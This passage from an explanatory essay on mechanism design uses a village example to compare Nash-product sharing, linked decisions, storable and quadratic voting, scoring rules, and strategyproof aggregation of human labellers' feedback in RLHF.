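Her report doesn't affect the denominator. The numerator is the Nash product calculated with her true value, and the first step maximizes it when she reports honestly. So she can't gain by lying, whatever the others report.

The drawback is that the village wastes some of the goods. If three people all want the same meadow, each would get a third under Nash's rule, or half if one of the others were absent. Each therefore keeps (1/3 × 1/3) / (1/2 × 1/2) = 4/9 of their third, and more than half the meadow goes to nobody. Cole and colleagues prove that everyone gets at least 1/e, or about 37%, of the value of their share under Nash's rule. They also prove that no truthful mechanism can guarantee each of n people more than (n + 1)/(2n) of that value, which is two thirds for three people and approaches one half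 as the group grows.

The mechanism still works when people have private world models, because reporting honestly is each person's best strategy whatever they believe about the others. It requires that half of a bundle be worth half as much as the whole, or at least that value change with size in a similarly regular way. Ada's communal labour would not meet this requirement if a half-repaired shrine were worthless to her.

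Cole and colleagues' rule doesn't carry over to a shared action like fencing the grove, because it assumes that people care only about their own bundles, so that the group can reduce one person's share without affecting anyone else. Under their formula, Ada should keep 63% of her gain over Leave, Ben 97% and Cora 69%, but a chance of falling back on Leave would reduce all three gains by the same percentage. The village could penalise Cora alone by burning some of the timber money, which nobody else values, but it can't remove 37% of the ancestors' presence from Ada's gain.

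It could instead take grain from Ada, but that would require knowing how many points on her scale a sack of grain is worth. She could misreport that too, unless the payment rule made honesty worthwhile.

### Rationing strong claims

Groups that make many decisions can limit how often people claim to feel strongly. *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (Jackson and Sonnenschein, 2007) gives an example in which two people make a series of yes-or-no decisions, and each is equally likely to have a strong or a weak preference for either side. If they disagree on a single decision, the group would like to favour the person who cares more, but both would claim to care strongly. With two decisions, the group can ask each person which one matters more. In this example, a simple vote with ties broken by a coin picks the wrong side one time in eight, and linking two decisions in this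 way reduces that to one time in sixteen.

The general method works as follows.

1. The group chooses a rule it would like to apply if everyone were honest. The rule must be Pareto efficient when people evaluate it before learning their preferences.
2. Each person reports a preference for every decision, but must use each possible preference as often as it is expected to occur. In the example, half of the reports must be strong.
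3. The group applies its rule as if the reports were true.

Someone who cares strongly about the market day and weakly about the well has no reason to swap the two reports, since this would give them less influence where they care more. A person may still have to lie sometimes, for example if they care strongly about more than half of the decisions. Jackson and Sonnenschein show that the share of these forced lies shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√K, where K is the number of decisions, so quadrupling the number of decisions roughly halves it. As K grows, each person's average utility approaches what it would be if everyone were honest, and a person who is as honest as the ration allows can secure this level whatever the others do. *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)* (Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel, 2022) corrects a bound in the definition of approximate honesty, but the main result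 still holds with a looser bound.

The method compares each of a person's preferences only with that person's other preferences, so Ada and Cora don't need a common scale. But they need to agree on how often each preference occurs, and the method assumes that preferences are independent across people and decisions. Without this common prior, the village could still give everyone the same ration, but it would lose the guarantee. If Ada cares strongly about four decisions in five, the ration will often force her to understate how strongly she cares.

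She may also have a reason to lie about which decisions matter most to her. If she is sure that Cora will use a strong claim on the grove, she may save her own for the path, where she expects less resistance, even if she cares more about the grove. Jackson and Sonnenschein rule this out by assuming that people's expectations about one another's reports are similar for every decision. The village has only one grove, so it would have to link the decision about the grove to decisions of a different kind.

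### Votes that people can save or buy

Storable votes are a simpler form of rationing. In *Storable votes*, Casella (2005) proposed giving each committee member one vote per meeting, to use then or save for later. The side with the most votes wins each yes-or-no decision. If Ada abstains from two meetings, she can cast three votes to send the path round the grove and outvote Ben and Cora, provided they have spent their earlier votes. Her bluff about Saturday markets wouldn't help her here, because she has no trading partner to deceive.

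Casella works out the case of two voters and two meetings. Each voter should use the first vote only if their preference is at least as strong as average. If all strengths up to a maximum are equally likely and the future counts as much as the present, the threshold is half the maximum. Each voter's expected gain over deciding by coin toss is then 12.5% larger than with ordinary votes. A voter who picks the wrong threshold still does better than under ordinary voting, as long as the threshold isn't at either extreme. With more voters, the system doesn't always beat ordinary voting, but the analysis suggests that it is still likely to if there are enough voters or meetings, or if opinions are not too polarised.

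In the laboratory, storable votes worked about as well as theory predicted. *An Experimental Study of Storable Votes* (Casella, Gelman and Palfrey, 2006) found that people cast more votes when they cared more, and that efficiency was close to the theory's prediction even though people didn't follow its exact strategies. *Minorities and Storable Votes* (Casella, Palfrey and Riezman, 2005) found that a minority could sometimes win when it cared a lot and the majority cared little, with little or no loss in overall efficiency.

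Quadratic voting lets people buy extra votes at a rising price. Casting n votes on an issue costs n² credits, so one vote costs 1 credit, two cost 4 and three cost 9. People stop buying when the next vote would cost more than it is worth to them. If everyone values credits equally and thinks a vote has the same chance of changing the result, each person buys votes in proportion to how much they care about the issue. On the path, Ada's scores differ by 80 points and Ben's and Cora's by 5, so she would buy 16 times as many votes as either of them and pay 256 times as many credits.

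Villagers can use either system without understanding one another's reasons. But neither is strategyproof, because the best number of votes to cast depends on how a villager expects the others to vote. Casella's calculations assume that everyone knows how strong the others' preferences tend to be. In quadratic voting, Ada would buy fewer votes than her feelings warrant if she thought the result was already certain, and Cora would buy more than hers warrant if credits were worth little to her. Both systems also work best on yes-or-no questions. If the village splits the choice among its four actions into a series of such questions, people can again gain by voting in an early round against an action they like.

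### Paying for honest predictions

A policy that rewards good predictors gives people a reason to misstate their probabilities. A proper scoring rule counters this with a reward that people expect to be largest when they report their true probability. The lottery for a sack of grain described earlier is an example. If Ada's true probability of a good harvest is μ and she reports r, her overall chance of winning the grain is

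1 − μ + μ² − (μ − r)²,

which is largest when r = μ. This works without a common prior, because Ada compares her report only with her own belief.

The reward must outweigh Alice's stake in the decision. In the bet on the cake, if Bob is honest, Alice can raise her expected utility from 27 to 29 by claiming to be 54% sure of red instead of 90%. Under a scoring rule of the same form, this lie would reduce her chance of winning the prize by 0.36², or about 13 percentage points. To deter the lie, the prize must be worth more than 15 to her, on a scale where the whole cake is worth 30. She must also value the prize equally whatever the colour of the cake.

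Scoring rules can't reward forecasts about the ancestors, because nobody can check them. Peer prediction is meant for such cases. It rewards people for how well their reports predict other people's reports, but its standard form assumes a common prior, which Ada and Cora don't have. If the village simply rewarded agreement, Ada would have an incentive to deny her ancestors.

### Strategic feedback in AI training

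A version of this problem arises in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a language model on labellers' comparisons of pairs of responses. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that some of this training works like a Borda count, so labellers can gain by misreporting.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies k labellers who each compare n fixed pairs of responses. Each labeller's reward for a response is a weighted sum of known features, such as politeness or length, and only the labeller knows the weights. The developer wants the highest average reward.

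In one example, the first labeller cares only about feature 1 and the second only about feature 2. Response a has half a unit of each feature, and response b has three quarters of a unit of the first and none of the second. If both report honestly, the developer picks response a, which has a total of 1 against 0.75 for response b. If the first labeller pretends to dislike feature 2 as much as he likes feature 1, the reported total for response a falls to 0.5. The developer then picks response b, and the first labeller's true reward rises from 0.5 to 0.75.

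Kleine Buening and colleagues use the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem to show that, in the worst case, a strategyproof method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average reward, however much data it has. One labeller may dictate responses that the others dislike, or the method may be confined to two responses that nobody values. To do better, they accept a small incentive to lie and add assumptions. Their algorithm, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, works as follows:

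1. For each labeller, estimate the weights that best explain their comparisons, along with a range of other plausible weights.
2. For each feature, take the median weight across labellers, for every combination of plausible weights.
3. Choose the policy whose reward is highest when judged by the least favourable of these medians.

Using the median limits the effect of exaggeration. If three labellers give politeness weights of 1, 2 and 6, raising the 6 to 60 changes the mean from 3 to 21 but leaves the median at 2. The bound on what a labeller can gain by lying is proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons, so four times as many comparisons halve it. The comparisons must cover all the policies that a lie might lead to, not just the best policy. The average reward approaches the optimum as the number of labellers grows, provided that the number of comparisons from each labeller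 grows fast enough.

These results assume that the developer can adjust every feature independently. The village can't do this with actions, because raising the probability of Fence lowers the probability of something else. A median rule would still do well in the original grove example, where the median scores are 60 for Fence, 70 for Thin, 0 for Clear and 30 for Leave, and Ada can't change the result by lowering her score for Thin. But Cora could gain by misreporting if the list also included an orchard that Ada scores at 65, Ben at 40 and Cora at 75. The orchard's median is 65, so Thin still wins if everyone is honest. If Cora lowers her score for Thin from 70 to 50, Thin's median falls to 50 and the village plants the orchard, which she prefers.

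Wojtowicz and colleagues study a model that faces many separate choices between two responses. They assume that utilities are again weighted sums of shared features, and that the developer knows how often each choice will come up. People always do best by reporting honestly if the developer settles each choice by a vote that counts only which side each person prefers, and if more support for a side never hurts it. Majority voting meets these conditions, as does random dictatorship, which follows a randomly drawn person. A single model can at least approximately reproduce the average effects of random dictatorship by varying its responses in the right proportions.

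The analysis also covers the common practice of pooling labels without recording who gave them. On average, the resulting model acts as if it answered each question by picking a labeller at random and copying their choice. This is strategyproof if labellers always choose the side they prefer. But if their choices are noisy, how often they pick a side indicates how strongly they prefer it, so they can exaggerate by picking it more consistently.

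These methods can let a majority's weak preference override a minority's strong one, as in the village's vote on the path. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the loss from random dictatorship can be arbitrarily large. In their data on kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and language-model responses, random dictatorship lost only a limited share of the best possible total, although some people still ended up worse off than if the model had chosen at random.

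The village could also vote separately on unrelated yes-or-no questions without asking anyone to explain their world model. But each person's score for a set of answers would have to equal the sum of their scores for the individual answers, and Ada's would not if her view of the market day depended on where the path goes.
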